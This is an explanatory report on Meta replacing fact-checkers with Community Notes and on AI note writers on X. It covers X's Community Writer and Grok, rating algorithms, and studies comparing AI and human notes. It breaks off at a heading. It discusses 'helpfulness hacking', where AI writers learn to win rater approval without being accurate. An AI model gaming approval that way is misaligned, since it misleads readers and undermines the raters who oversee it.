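Under Meta's fact-checking partnerships, professional fact-checkers attached verdicts to false posts, and Meta then showed those posts to fewer people. The company's version of Community Notes does only part of this. It can add context, even to posts that Meta kept off limits to fact-checkers, including those of politicians, but it does not reduce how many people see a false post. One publication checked Instagram posts that a news agency had debunked and found notes on only 3% of them.

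### How the partnerships worked

Meta, then called Facebook, launched its fact-checking programme in December 2016. By January 2025 it had contracts with ten organisations in the United States and similar arrangements covering about 119 countries. Catalanello and Sanders (2025) had first-hand knowledge of the programme because they wrote for PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site that joined at the start.

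Meta's software identified posts that might need fact-checking. It used feedback from users, how fast a post was spreading and how people responded to it, and it searched for keywords during major news events. Fact-checkers chose which of these posts to check by their own editorial standards. They then did original reporting, using interviews, public data and primary sources, and published an article setting out the evidence.

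The fact-checker also gave the post a rating. *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn*, from the Polish news site XYZ, lists six: False, Manipulated (which Meta calls "Altered"), Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True. Meta then decided what to do with the post. According to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, Meta could reduce the distribution of posts rated False, Altered or Partly False, stop recommending them and reject them as adverts. It also added a label linking to the fact-checker's article, and warned people who had shared the post or were trying to.

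Fact-checkers could not remove content. Meta also exempted opinion, posts without a verifiable claim and anything politicians said from fact-checking, including false statements by a president or a candidate.

Meta's AI applied most of the fact-check labels. Once a fact-checker had rated a post, the AI looked for others that made the same claim and attached the same fact-check to them. Meta labelled 49.34 million items in the EU in 2025, either directly or through this matching, according to company reports cited in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). Journalists could not have checked that many posts in a year, so nearly all of the labels must have come from matching. People decided whether a claim was true and AI applied their decision to the copies, whereas Meta's moderation LLMs now make the decision themselves.

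Users who objected could appeal to the fact-checkers or correct the post, and the fact-checkers could then withdraw the rating. Meta paid for the work but left certification to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), whose code of practice commits members to non-partisanship and a transparent method. In Europe, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) also certifies partners.

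### Did the labels work?

XYZ cites a 2024 analysis that pooled 21 experiments and found that warning labels reduced belief in false claims by 27.6% on average and sharing by 24.7%. If 40 people in 100 would have believed a false headline without a label, about 29 would believe it with one. Catalanello and Sanders, who appear to be describing the same research, report that among people who distrusted fact-checkers, labels still reduced belief by nearly 13% and sharing by 17%.

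Evidence from the platforms is harder to interpret. The EFCSN (2025), arguing the fact-checkers' case to the Oversight Board, cited Meta figures showing that users gave up on 47% of their attempts to reshare fact-checked posts on Facebook and 46% on Instagram. However, some people would abandon a share whenever a warning interrupted it, and the figures include no comparison group. The EFCSN's figure that 95% of users do not click through to content labelled false has the same problem. An 18-month study covered by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, may be better evidence. It found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement with false information.

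Meta rarely reversed its decisions to demote content after a fact-check. In the EU, it demoted 13.9 million items because of fact-checks and reversed 1,849 of those demotions, or about one in 7,500. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, an academic commentary on Meta's decision, takes these figures from a report Meta filed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The EFCSN's figure covers only appealed cases, so, like YouTube's count of reinstated videos in 2020, it leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged. Fewer than 4% of appeals against fact-checks on Facebook succeeded, compared with over 60% for other moderated content. But fact-checkers were ruling on their own verdicts and may have been reluctant to admit mistakes. An audit sample would have shown how often the verdicts were wrong.

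### Complaints about the fact-checkers

Zuckerberg's complaint about mistakes and censorship applied mainly to moderation. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said 10–20% of the company's removals might have been errors. Fact-checkers had not made those removals.

Neil Brown, president of the institute that owns PolitiFact, replied that "Fact-checkers never censored anything." He was right that fact-checkers didn't remove posts. But they knew that a False rating would usually cut a post's reach, so they had more influence over what people saw than he implied. Someone who thinks a platform should never suppress a legal post, even a false one, has a consistent reason to prefer notes.

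Kaplan's charge of political bias was more specific. He said that fact-checkers' views showed in what they chose to check, and that they checked too many posts most people would regard as legitimate political debate. Mantzarlis answered that the right shares more misinformation, which would explain more verdicts against the right. The low reversal rate doesn't rebut Kaplan's charge, because a fact-checker can pick targets unfairly and still get every verdict right. To test the charge, researchers would need to see which false posts US fact-checkers were offered and passed over. Meta was well placed to publish that data because its software supplied the candidate posts, but Indicator notes that Zuckerberg provided no evidence.

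Some academic critics argue that rating political claims on a scale from true to false works badly, because such claims often depend on which data the speaker selects and what the speaker values. Meta's exemption for opinion dealt with part of this problem.

Professional checking is also slow and expensive, and ten US organisations could investigate only a small share of what Americans posted. In some cases, Community Notes contributors on X have flagged misleading posts before the professionals did. The programme used matching to address these limits. Even if the first verdict came late, Meta could apply it to later copies without delay, although this didn't help with claims that no fact-checker had picked up.

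Many fact-checkers also came to rely on Meta, whose platforms they were checking, as a primary source of income. Researchers have asked whether some put Meta's priorities ahead of their own. Fact-checkers reply that they choose claims and reach verdicts independently. But the contracts make outside scrutiny difficult. When XYZ asked the Polish organisation Demagog about its work with Meta, a director declined to give details because of a confidentiality clause.

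### What replaced them in the United States

The US programme ended on 7 April 2025, and the first notes began to appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta built the system from X's open-source algorithm, which publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

Meta's public guide, *Community Notes*, sets out the rules. Contributors must be adults with a verified phone number or two-factor authentication and an account more than six months old. A note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. A contributor has to rate ten notes before their ratings count. Users can ask for a note on a post, but volunteers decide whether to write one.

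| Decision | Fact-checking partnerships | Meta's Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts are eligible | Meta, which exempts politicians and opinion | Meta, which includes politicians and opinion but exempts adverts |
| Which posts to check | Fact-checkers, from posts that Meta's software finds | Contributors, who can also act on users' requests |
| What the judgement is about | Whether a claim is accurate | Whether a note is helpful |
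| Whether to label copies | Meta's software | Raters, for near-identical posts in the same app |
| Whether to reduce distribution | Meta, after a False, Altered or Partly False rating | Nobody, because notes do not affect distribution |
| Objections from the post's author | Fact-checkers | A different group of contributors |

The replacement fills a gap in the old programme by including politicians, but it opens another by no longer reducing the distribution of labelled posts. A label can help only the people who see it and take it in, while reduced distribution also protects people who would have ignored the label. Meta notifies some people who had already reposted, commented on or requested a note for a post, which may reach a few who saw the false claim before the note appeared.

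Notes also spread to copies less easily. According to Meta's guide, when its systems detect identical or nearly identical posts, raters can agree to add the note to those as well. Mündges, whose article appeared two weeks after the guide was updated, writes that every duplicate has to go through the whole process again. The guide is the better source on how the system works, but Mündges is still right that the process is slower, because people must approve the match. Notes can also be copied only within one app, so a note on a Facebook post will not carry over to the same picture on Instagram. Asking people first does have an advantage, since software can mistake a post debunking a claim for one repeating it.

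The new system also keeps less stable records. A published note can disappear and reappear for two weeks as ratings come in, after which its status is locked. If the person who wrote it leaves the programme, the note disappears from view even if nobody found anything wrong with it, and Meta permanently deletes it after 30 days.

### How much the notes cover

By September 2025, about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, and Meta had published about 900 of them (6%). A year later, Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta also said that over 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July 2026.

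Meta's announcement doesn't make clear whether contributors had written 50,000 notes or Meta had published that many. Mündges assumes they were published. The alternative is hard to believe, because at the old publication rate of 6%, only 3,000 notes would have appeared in 17 months, or about six a day. Meta says notes now appear at twice the daily volume of the old fact-checks, so the ten professional organisations would have published only about three a day between them, and they surely managed more. If Mündges is right, the number of published notes has grown more than fiftyfold in a year, but there is still only one for every 28 contributors.

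He contrasts the 50,000 notes with the 49 million items labelled in the EU. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the EU figure consists mostly of copies and the number of notes does not show how many copies carried them. It also casts doubt on a Meta spokesperson's claim to Indicator that notes now label twice as many posts a day as the US fact-checking programme did. Fifty thousand notes in 17 months is about 100 a day. Even if the current rate is several times higher, the claim would imply that the US programme labelled only a few hundred posts a day, while the EU programme labelled about 135,000 items a day. Meta was probably counting the fact-checkers' original verdicts, not the copies. Mündges knows of no published US figures that would settle this.

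A large number of notes would be a poor substitute for fact-checks if they were on the wrong posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. He found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% of the posts AFP had checked on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about a children's vaccine, nicotine curing neurological disorders, and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

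Mantzarlis helped to set up the programme that notes replaced, and he measured the notes only against posts that one agency, AFP, chose to check. Contributors may have been correcting false posts that AFP didn't check. But a fact-checker under the old programme could have labelled every one of AFP's chosen posts, so 3% is very low even if notes do well elsewhere. Meta replied that its system is younger than X's and needs time. That may be true, although after five years X's system reached only a fifth of the posts AFP checked.

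The 200 million figure shows that notes reach many people, but not what those people learned. A few notes on very popular posts could account for much of the total. The notes appear in small type, partly hidden behind a "more" link, and readers have to open a pop-up to find the source. Many of a post's viewers may also have seen it before the note appeared.

The change has left some American posts without a correction for users outside the United States. Those users can't see notes written in the United States, and Mündges writes that Meta also discourages foreign fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country. A false story from a US page can therefore reach someone in Ireland without the American note or a label from an Irish fact-checker.

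### Where the partnerships continue

In early 2026 Meta still worked with fact-checkers in more than 100 countries. Indicator confirmed that the company had renewed many contracts outside the US until the end of 2026, often for much less money. Meta still plans to introduce notes worldwide.

EU law makes it harder for Meta to end its fact-checking partnerships. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the European Commission has stressed that Meta should assess the risks before ending its partnerships in the EU and publish the results. Mikołaj Rogalewicz, a Polish disinformation expert, told XYZ that he considers EU regulation one of the main reasons the programme has survived. Meta said it had no concrete plans to end the programme in Europe.

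Latin America may be the next region to lose Meta's fact-checking partnerships. On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina, but not in Brazil. Contributors can sign up, but the public can't see any notes yet, and fact-checking continues. Meta intends to publish notes and move away from the partnerships once it is confident that notes work well there. Fourteen organisations in the region take part in the partnerships, according to LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checkers. The network wants Meta to keep both systems.

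In November 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out of an expansion of notes. The Board answered on 26 March 2026. It advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and recommended initially leaving out those with a history of large disinformation networks. In countries with repressive governments, Meta should wait until it could show that it protected contributors' identities. The Board urged caution around elections, and in places where Meta could not support the languages people use or internet access was unreliable. It also warned about societies with several overlapping divisions, such as religion, caste and language. The algorithm checks for agreement across one main division, so a majority that disagrees about politics could still agree on a misleading note about a minority.

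The IFCN says Meta is already ignoring this advice. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026), the organization cited arbitrary detention of dissidents in Nicaragua, disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador, and instability in Venezuela. Meta did not address the criticism directly and said there were no changes to fact-checking "at this time".

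A test with hidden notes cannot mislead readers, and the Board itself recommended testing first. But the risk to contributors begins before any notes are shown. Someone in Nicaragua who signs up and writes about a government post has already left a record with Meta, whether or not the public sees the note. The Board had asked for the criteria Meta would use to choose countries, with an update every six months. In June, Meta's *Community Notes PAO* promised to carry out this recommendation "in part". On 10 September, the Oversight Board (2026) said it had not received the first report.

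The Board also noticed a contradiction in Meta's position. Meta has made the success of notes the condition for ending fact-checking in Latin America. But it had told the Board that notes and fact-checking serve different purposes, because fact-checkers rate factual claims while notes add context to anything. If so, the success of notes is no reason to end fact-checking.

### Can notes do without the professionals?

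Borenstein, Warren and colleagues studied notes on X in *Can community notes replace professional fact-checkers?* (2025). According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), Borenstein's team found that one note in twenty explicitly refers to a fact-checking source, and that the share is higher on sensitive topics. Contributors relied on fact-checks especially for claims that belonged to a larger narrative. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita counted the sources that notes cite and found that fact-checks came third, after Wikipedia and other posts on X.

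Links alone can't show how many notes would disappear along with the fact-checkers. Only one in twenty notes links to a fact-check, which suggests little dependence. A volunteer who sees an old photograph passed off as new, for example, can link to the original without a journalist's help. The figure may even overstate dependence, because some contributors who cited a fact-check would have found another source without it. But it also leaves out anyone who learned from a fact-check where to look and then cited the original document.

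The notes most at risk from cuts to fact-checking are probably those on health, elections and other subjects where establishing the facts takes days of work or expert knowledge. Volunteers can find and summarise a published answer, but few will phone a hospital or request public records for a 500-character note. The Oversight Board expects these cuts to weaken notes for this reason, most of all in countries with few other reliable media.

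Volunteers and professionals often agree when they assess the same posts, but they tend to choose different ones. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that contributors on X favour posts by influential users with many followers, while professionals more often check smaller accounts. This suggests that either group would leave gaps if it worked alone, which is a good argument for having both.

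Fact-checkers' finances have worsened since Meta's announcement. In an IFCN survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, reported by PressOne.PH, some 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis, although 62% had gained readers or viewers in 2025. Meta's average share of their income fell from 45.5% to 34.3%, and grants overtook it as the largest source. Cuts to USAID, the US foreign aid agency, worsened their finances further. According to Vera Files, one manager told a webinar that reduced contracts with Meta and USAID had immediately put her organisation into deficit.

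So far, the losses have been smaller than some feared. In January 2025 the managing editor of the US site Check Your Fact said "we are done in a few months" (Fox News, *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg’s pivot*). Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* counted 437 fact-checking projects worldwide, 6% below the peak of 464 in 2024. But surviving projects may have made cuts that this count doesn't capture, and many still receive money from Meta. If Meta ended the remaining partnerships, the average organisation in the IFCN survey would lose about a third of its income.

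The EFCSN has suggested combining the two systems by having Meta publish certified fact-checkers' notes automatically or give their ratings more weight. This would restore some of the speed and expertise that Meta gave up. It would also give professionals special authority in a system that Meta built to avoid relying on them, and it would work only if someone kept paying for the fact-checks.

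## Who decides in Community Notes now that AI writes most of the notes shown?

People still decide which notes appear on X, because only human contributors can rate them, but AI now writes most of the notes shown. In June 2026, one AI program built by X's staff wrote 52% of all notes rated helpful. The program also chooses which posts to write about and withdraws some of its notes before raters finish judging them, so raters control less of the process than the rules suggest.

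### How the algorithm chooses notes

X's algorithm requires agreement between raters who usually disagree before it publishes a note, because if a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could publish whatever notes it liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues designed this method while working at Twitter and describe it in *Birdwatch* (2022).

The algorithm uses only the ratings, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts how a rater *u* will judge a note *n*:

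predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's. The algorithm works both out from past patterns of agreement, and in practice the scale runs roughly from the political left to the right. Multiplying them gives a positive number if the rater and the note lean the same way, and a negative one if they lean opposite ways.
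- i_n is the helpfulness that generosity and viewpoint do not explain. This is the note's score.

A note that scores 0.40 or higher becomes "Currently Rated Helpful". One that scores −0.08 or lower becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful", which amounts to a rejection. Notes with scores in between remain undecided and keep the label "Needs More Ratings".

The algorithm chooses these values to reproduce the real ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the one on f_n, so if a shared viewpoint could explain why people liked a note, the algorithm attributes most of their approval to that viewpoint.

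Suppose two notes each have 20 ratings, all "helpful". All of note A's raters lean right (f_u = 1). Note B has ten raters from the right and ten from the left (f_u = −1). If μ is 0.4 and all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), the algorithm has to account for the remaining 0.6 in both cases.

| | Note A, one side | Note B, both sides |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings | 20 | 20 |
| Credit to viewpoint (f_n) | 0.5 | 0 |
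| Score (i_n) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Result | Undecided | Shown |

For note A, the viewpoint f_n and the score i_n only have to add up to 0.6, and the total penalty is smallest when f_n is 0.5 and i_n is 0.1. For note B, the whole 0.6 has to go into the score, because any viewpoint that raised the prediction for right-leaning raters would lower it for left-leaning ones.

The algorithm also predicts that a left-leaning rater would give note A a rating of 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0, although no left-leaning rater has rated it. A good note can therefore stay hidden simply because nobody on the other side has seen it.

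Early tests suggested that agreement between opponents was a reasonable guide to whether a note was true, though not proof. In a 2022 survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw notes that the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet. Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Both studies were done before AI writers joined.

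Organised groups can still interfere with ratings. CJR's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that was rated helpful about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The person who wrote the misleading post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note down, and within about a day its status was undecided again. Journalism researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals from two channels.

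### How AI note writers qualify

X opened its interface for AI note writers to outside developers in September 2025. The rules appear in Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, whose authors run Community Notes at SpaceXAI. Before raters see any of a program's notes, it has to pass three automatic tests on its latest 50:

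- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
- A classifier must find at least 98% of them free of harassment and abuse.
- A model trained on past ratings scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the lowest fifth of past helpful notes, and at most 30% may score below the lowest twentieth.

None of these tests checks whether a note is true. Raters have to judge that, and they see a label saying that AI wrote the note. Of the 65 accounts that began the tests, 32 later submitted notes for rating and 19 were still active in mid-2026.

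AI writers can only write about posts that X supplies in four feeds. These are mainly posts on which users have requested a note or asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day and is open to every approved writer. The largest has about 24,400, and to use it a writer needs at least 100 more helpful notes than rejected ones over 90 days, among other conditions. Half of the posts in the largest feed are less than about three hours old when they arrive, compared with ten hours for the smallest.

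The number of notes a writer may submit each day depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (CRH − CRNH) ÷ (CRH + CRNH + NMR)

CRH is the number of helpful notes, CRNH the number rejected and NMR the number undecided. For example, a writer might have submitted 50 notes a day for the past 14 days, or 700 in total. X would ignore 100 of them because they are undecided and have fewer than ten ratings. If raters found 105 of the other 600 helpful and rejected 15, leaving 480 undecided, the hit rate would be (105 − 15) ÷ 600 = 15%, and X would allow the writer 200 notes a day.

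If raters had rejected 15 of the helpful notes, the hit rate would have been (90 − 30) ÷ 600 = 10%, and the limit would have been 50 a day. A small change in raters' opinions can cut a writer's output by three quarters. The limit reaches its maximum of 500 at a hit rate of 20%.

These standards are demanding. Human writers' notes average a hit rate of about 1.4% on a similar measure, and an AI writer with that rate could submit about five notes a day.

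### X's own AI writer

X itself is the largest user of this interface. Its program, the Community Writer, has the same tests, feeds and quotas as everyone else's. X has published the code, including the instructions it gives its models.

The program predicts which posts could get a helpful note. Two Grok models then research those posts and either draft notes or produce no note. One is the general Grok 4.20 model, and X trained the other on Community Notes data to write the kind of notes raters had found helpful. Other models discard drafts that raters would probably dislike. One compares each draft with the program's latest 100 helpful notes and latest 100 failures.

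In this process, software filters out nearly all posts before raters have a note to judge. Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The program selected about 117,000 of them as promising, drafted notes for about 77,000 and submitted notes on 8,981, just over 1% of the feed. Raters found a note helpful on 946 of those.

After notes are submitted, another AI model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers from rating hopeless notes. But for the deleted notes, an AI's forecast replaces the community's verdict, and three early raters are a small sample of a community whose opposing sides the algorithm is supposed to represent.

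The program works well by its own aims. In June it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while using only 22% of all ratings. Helpful notes by the Community Writer received 55% of all views of helpful notes.

X itself probably produced most of the notes that Indicator attributed to eight anonymous AI contributors in May 2026. Indicator found that these eight wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of that month, and concluded that power over the system was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But X's Community Writer uses several accounts, and a month later it produced about the same share by itself.

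### Do raters prefer AI notes?

The studies seem to disagree. AI notes reached "helpful" status less often than human notes in one study and more often in two others.

| Study | Notes compared | AI notes that became helpful | Human notes that became helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer's notes, and human notes on the same set of posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
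| Purnell | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes from February to May 2026, leaving out collaborative notes | 14.1% | 9.0% |

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker built an AI note writer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Grok model gathered evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and, if so, wrote it. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared these with the 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings in all.

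Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, analysed 423,915 notes for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that opposes European-style regulation of content moderation. AI wrote 31,464 of them. Raters rejected AI notes less often than human ones. Among notes with a final rating of helpful or unhelpful, 88.8% of AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes.

AI notes succeeded at fairly similar rates in these studies, between 13% and 18%. The human rate varied much more. People's notes succeeded twice as often on the posts in Li and Bakker's experiment as on X as a whole, most likely because the posts were different. AI writers receive posts that many users already doubt, and these attract raters. Human contributors can write about any post, and many of their notes warn of cryptocurrency scams or argue that a post needs no note. Purnell's comparison therefore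 partly reflects differences between the posts, and overstates how much better AI writes notes.

Li and Bakker's raw figures are instead biased against their AI writer. It had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and where both a person and the AI wrote a note, the person's came first in 66% of cases. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the algorithm tends to give lower scores to notes with few ratings. About half of the AI notes were on posts where no person had written one, and those posts probably had fewer viewers.

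To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher than human notes, 0.21 against 0.18. The share of AI notes that would have reached "helpful" status was also a little higher, but that difference could have been due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two notes got the same rating in 71% of pairs. The AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest.

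When AI and human notes are compared on equal terms, raters judge the AI notes a little better, but nowhere near twice as good. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about one point among right-leaning raters.

Raters credited AI notes with better sources and less biased language. Their main complaint was that the note wasn't needed, which they cited in 37% of negative or lukewarm ratings of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI writer sometimes took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them. Purnell describes an AI note that accurately identified a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. Such errors resemble those that moderation models make with sarcasm, and they occur even when every fact in the note is right.

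### When AI drafts and people suggest changes

In February 2026 X began a second experiment, collaborative notes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that only contributors with a strong record as writers could start one. When they request a note, Grok drafts it. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the AI decides whether to publish a new version.

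This arrangement gives people more influence over the text than voting does, but it has produced few helpful notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes, on 10,600 posts. Only 1.8% reached helpful status. Even if that figure counts every version separately, at most about 3% of the posts received a helpful note this way.

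The suggestions did some good, as the final versions scored higher than the first drafts and notes with more revisions improved more. But too few people took part. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 41% of those who rated a first version came back for the second, so each revision needed largely new raters. Those who took part were unusually active and more politically polarised than other raters.

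Grok also decides the final wording. It adopted about 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but far fewer of those that questioned whether the post needed a note, which is the judgement AI writers are worst at. When a new version did take such comments into account, its score tended to rise.

Collaborative notes may still be useful on posts for which nobody else writes a note. More than three quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note, although those posts may have been harder to correct or less interesting to raters.

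### What notes achieve, and how late they arrive

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. In an experiment on Twitter, Wojcik and colleagues randomly showed notes to some users and hid them from others. Those who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. In later research on posts' overall spread, Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete their posts. However, replies become angrier once a post has a note, according to a study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review.

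Notes usually appear too late to prevent much sharing. In work covered by the same review, Renault and colleagues found that a note took 15 hours to appear on average, by which time a post had usually reached 80% of its audience. If the note then halves further sharing, it prevents only about a tenth of the post's total sharing. Zhang and colleagues put the average delay at 24 hours.

*More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) reports a much longer estimate from the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which calculated an average of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022. A few notes that wait for months can raise an average a lot. Purnell found that half of the notes that reached a verdict did so within about six hours of being written, but the average was more than 20 hours. Even so, the institute probably measured something different, because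 its figure is so far from the others.

AI can shorten only part of the delay. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But Purnell found that AI notes took as long to get a verdict as human notes did, because both depend on the same volunteers. The Community Writer's helpful notes had about 13% more views each than other writers' did. Speed may account for part of this gain, which is not large.

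The increase in coverage is more impressive, as the number of notes reaching helpful status each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. AI may help most on politics, where raters rarely agree. Purnell found that 15.8% of AI's political notes reached helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones, although the choice of posts also affects this comparison. Before AI writers arrived, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election were never shown to the public.

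### How much control raters have

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a proposal by academics and X staff, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them. On this argument, both people and AI could write notes, as long as only people rated them.

Raters' votes have kept some obvious mistakes from appearing. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes two AI notes that were stopped this way, one that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term and one written as if his presidency had ended in 2021.

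A rejected note can still do harm, though. In October 2025 an AI writer wrongly claimed that a video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a since-deleted tweet, and people accused the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation. The AI writer later corrected itself. Human contributors can write false drafts too, but a program can produce hundreds a day.

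Raters' time is the scarcest resource in Community Notes. In June 2026, more than half of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, in practice too few for a note to be rated helpful. Li and colleagues warned that AI could make this worse by flooding raters with notes, but X's quotas seem to have prevented that so far. In Purnell's data, AI notes needed about 304 ratings for each helpful note, compared with 908 for human notes. Some of that advantage comes from AI writers choosing more promising posts, but raters' time is still producing more notes that the public can see.

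Unnecessary notes also waste volunteers' time. Purnell counted 277,282 ratings in which volunteers marked an AI note as unneeded, and estimates that these took about 6,900 hours. He also calculates that if raters judged the 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings, about 6,200 more would be rated helpful. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those that attracted attention.

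A more serious danger is that AI writers learn to please raters without being right, which Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". A model rewarded for approval may learn to use a calm tone and a respectable-looking source, which persuade people whether or not the claim is correct. The quota rewards approval, and X trained one of its Grok models on it. The Community Writer's filters also push every note towards what succeeded recently, so notes may become more alike.

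There is no sign yet that this has made notes less accurate. In both Li and Bakker's experiment and Purnell's data, raters who disliked a note called it incorrect about equally often whether a person or an AI had written it. But a persuasive false note would fool these same raters. Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and the use of ratings, but did not test accuracy. To settle the question, experts would have to check a sample of helpful AI notes against the evidence. These experts might well include professional fact-checkers, whose work AI writers also draw on. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9% of its notes, compared with 0.7% for human writers.

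Voting cannot fix the concentration of note writing in one company, because raters can reject a bad note but cannot vote on one that nobody wrote. If Grok became less likely to correct a certain politician or kind of claim, raters would see fewer notes on that subject. X now controls the feeds, the model and the most productive note writer. Musk has accused Community Notes of being "gamed by governments & legacy media", according to Indicator.

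None of these studies shows that X has steered the notes in this way. Human contributors and other AI writers could fill a gap if they noticed it, and the published code and data make such gaps easier to find than on Meta's platforms. But a change in Grok's training would be harder to detect than a change in the published instructions, and filling the gaps depends on enough people continuing to write notes.

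### Are human writers leaving?

Some human note writers were leaving before AI arrived. Indicator reported in 2025 that the number of people who wrote at least one note a month had mostly declined that year, after staying between 30,000 and 40,000 in 2024. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still writing six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024.

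One cause may be that so few notes are ever published. The research behind Indicator's article compared newcomers whose first note scored just above 0.40, the threshold for publication, with those whose first note scored just below it. The two groups' notes should have been about equally good, but newcomers whose note was published were 5% more likely to write another. The effect is small, but it suggests that AI could discourage people if its notes took the places or ratings that human notes would have had.

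The strongest evidence that AI is not displacing human contributors is the number of notes they still write. According to Purnell, people wrote about 60,000 notes in September 2025 and 69,000 in February 2026, while the number written by AI rose from 93 to 8,109. People had written 54,000 in March when the data ended on about the 23rd, a pace that would have exceeded 70,000 for the full month.

However, those data end before AI writers were producing half of the helpful notes. They also count notes rather than contributors, so many people could have left without the total falling if a few very active contributors wrote more.

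Miller and colleagues also argue that AI adds to human work. In June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human note, and 30% had no AI note. They suggest that people saw the AI notes on the posts without a human note, found them good enough and decided not to write their own. If so, some of those people would have written a note without the AI, which is a mild form of displacement.

A rough calculation suggests that readers now see far more helpful notes in total, but that people write fewer of them than before. For every 100 helpful notes a day before AI writers started, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, as it had in June, people wrote at most 89, a drop of at least a tenth. The drop could be larger, because other AI writers also wrote some of the remaining 89.

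Readers gain from that exchange as long as the AI notes are accurate. The loss matters more for subjects AI handles badly. Li and Bakker's AI writer had its clearest advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and little or none on AI-generated images and videos. Miller and colleagues note that human notes often do best on fast-moving events and subjects that require detailed background knowledge. New contributors also have to earn the ability to write notes by rating other people's notes well, so someone who never joins as a writer may never become a rater either.

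## What happens when a chatbot answers fact-checking requests by itself?

X users who ask Grok whether a post is true usually get a public answer in about a minute. Most of these answers are on posts that have no Community Note. In the latest version of the main study, Grok's verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers almost as often as the fact-checkers' verdicts matched one another. But Grok has made serious mistakes with photos and videos from wars, and nobody approves its answers before they appear. In 2025, changes to its instructions repeatedly distorted its answers.

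### How Grok produces an answer

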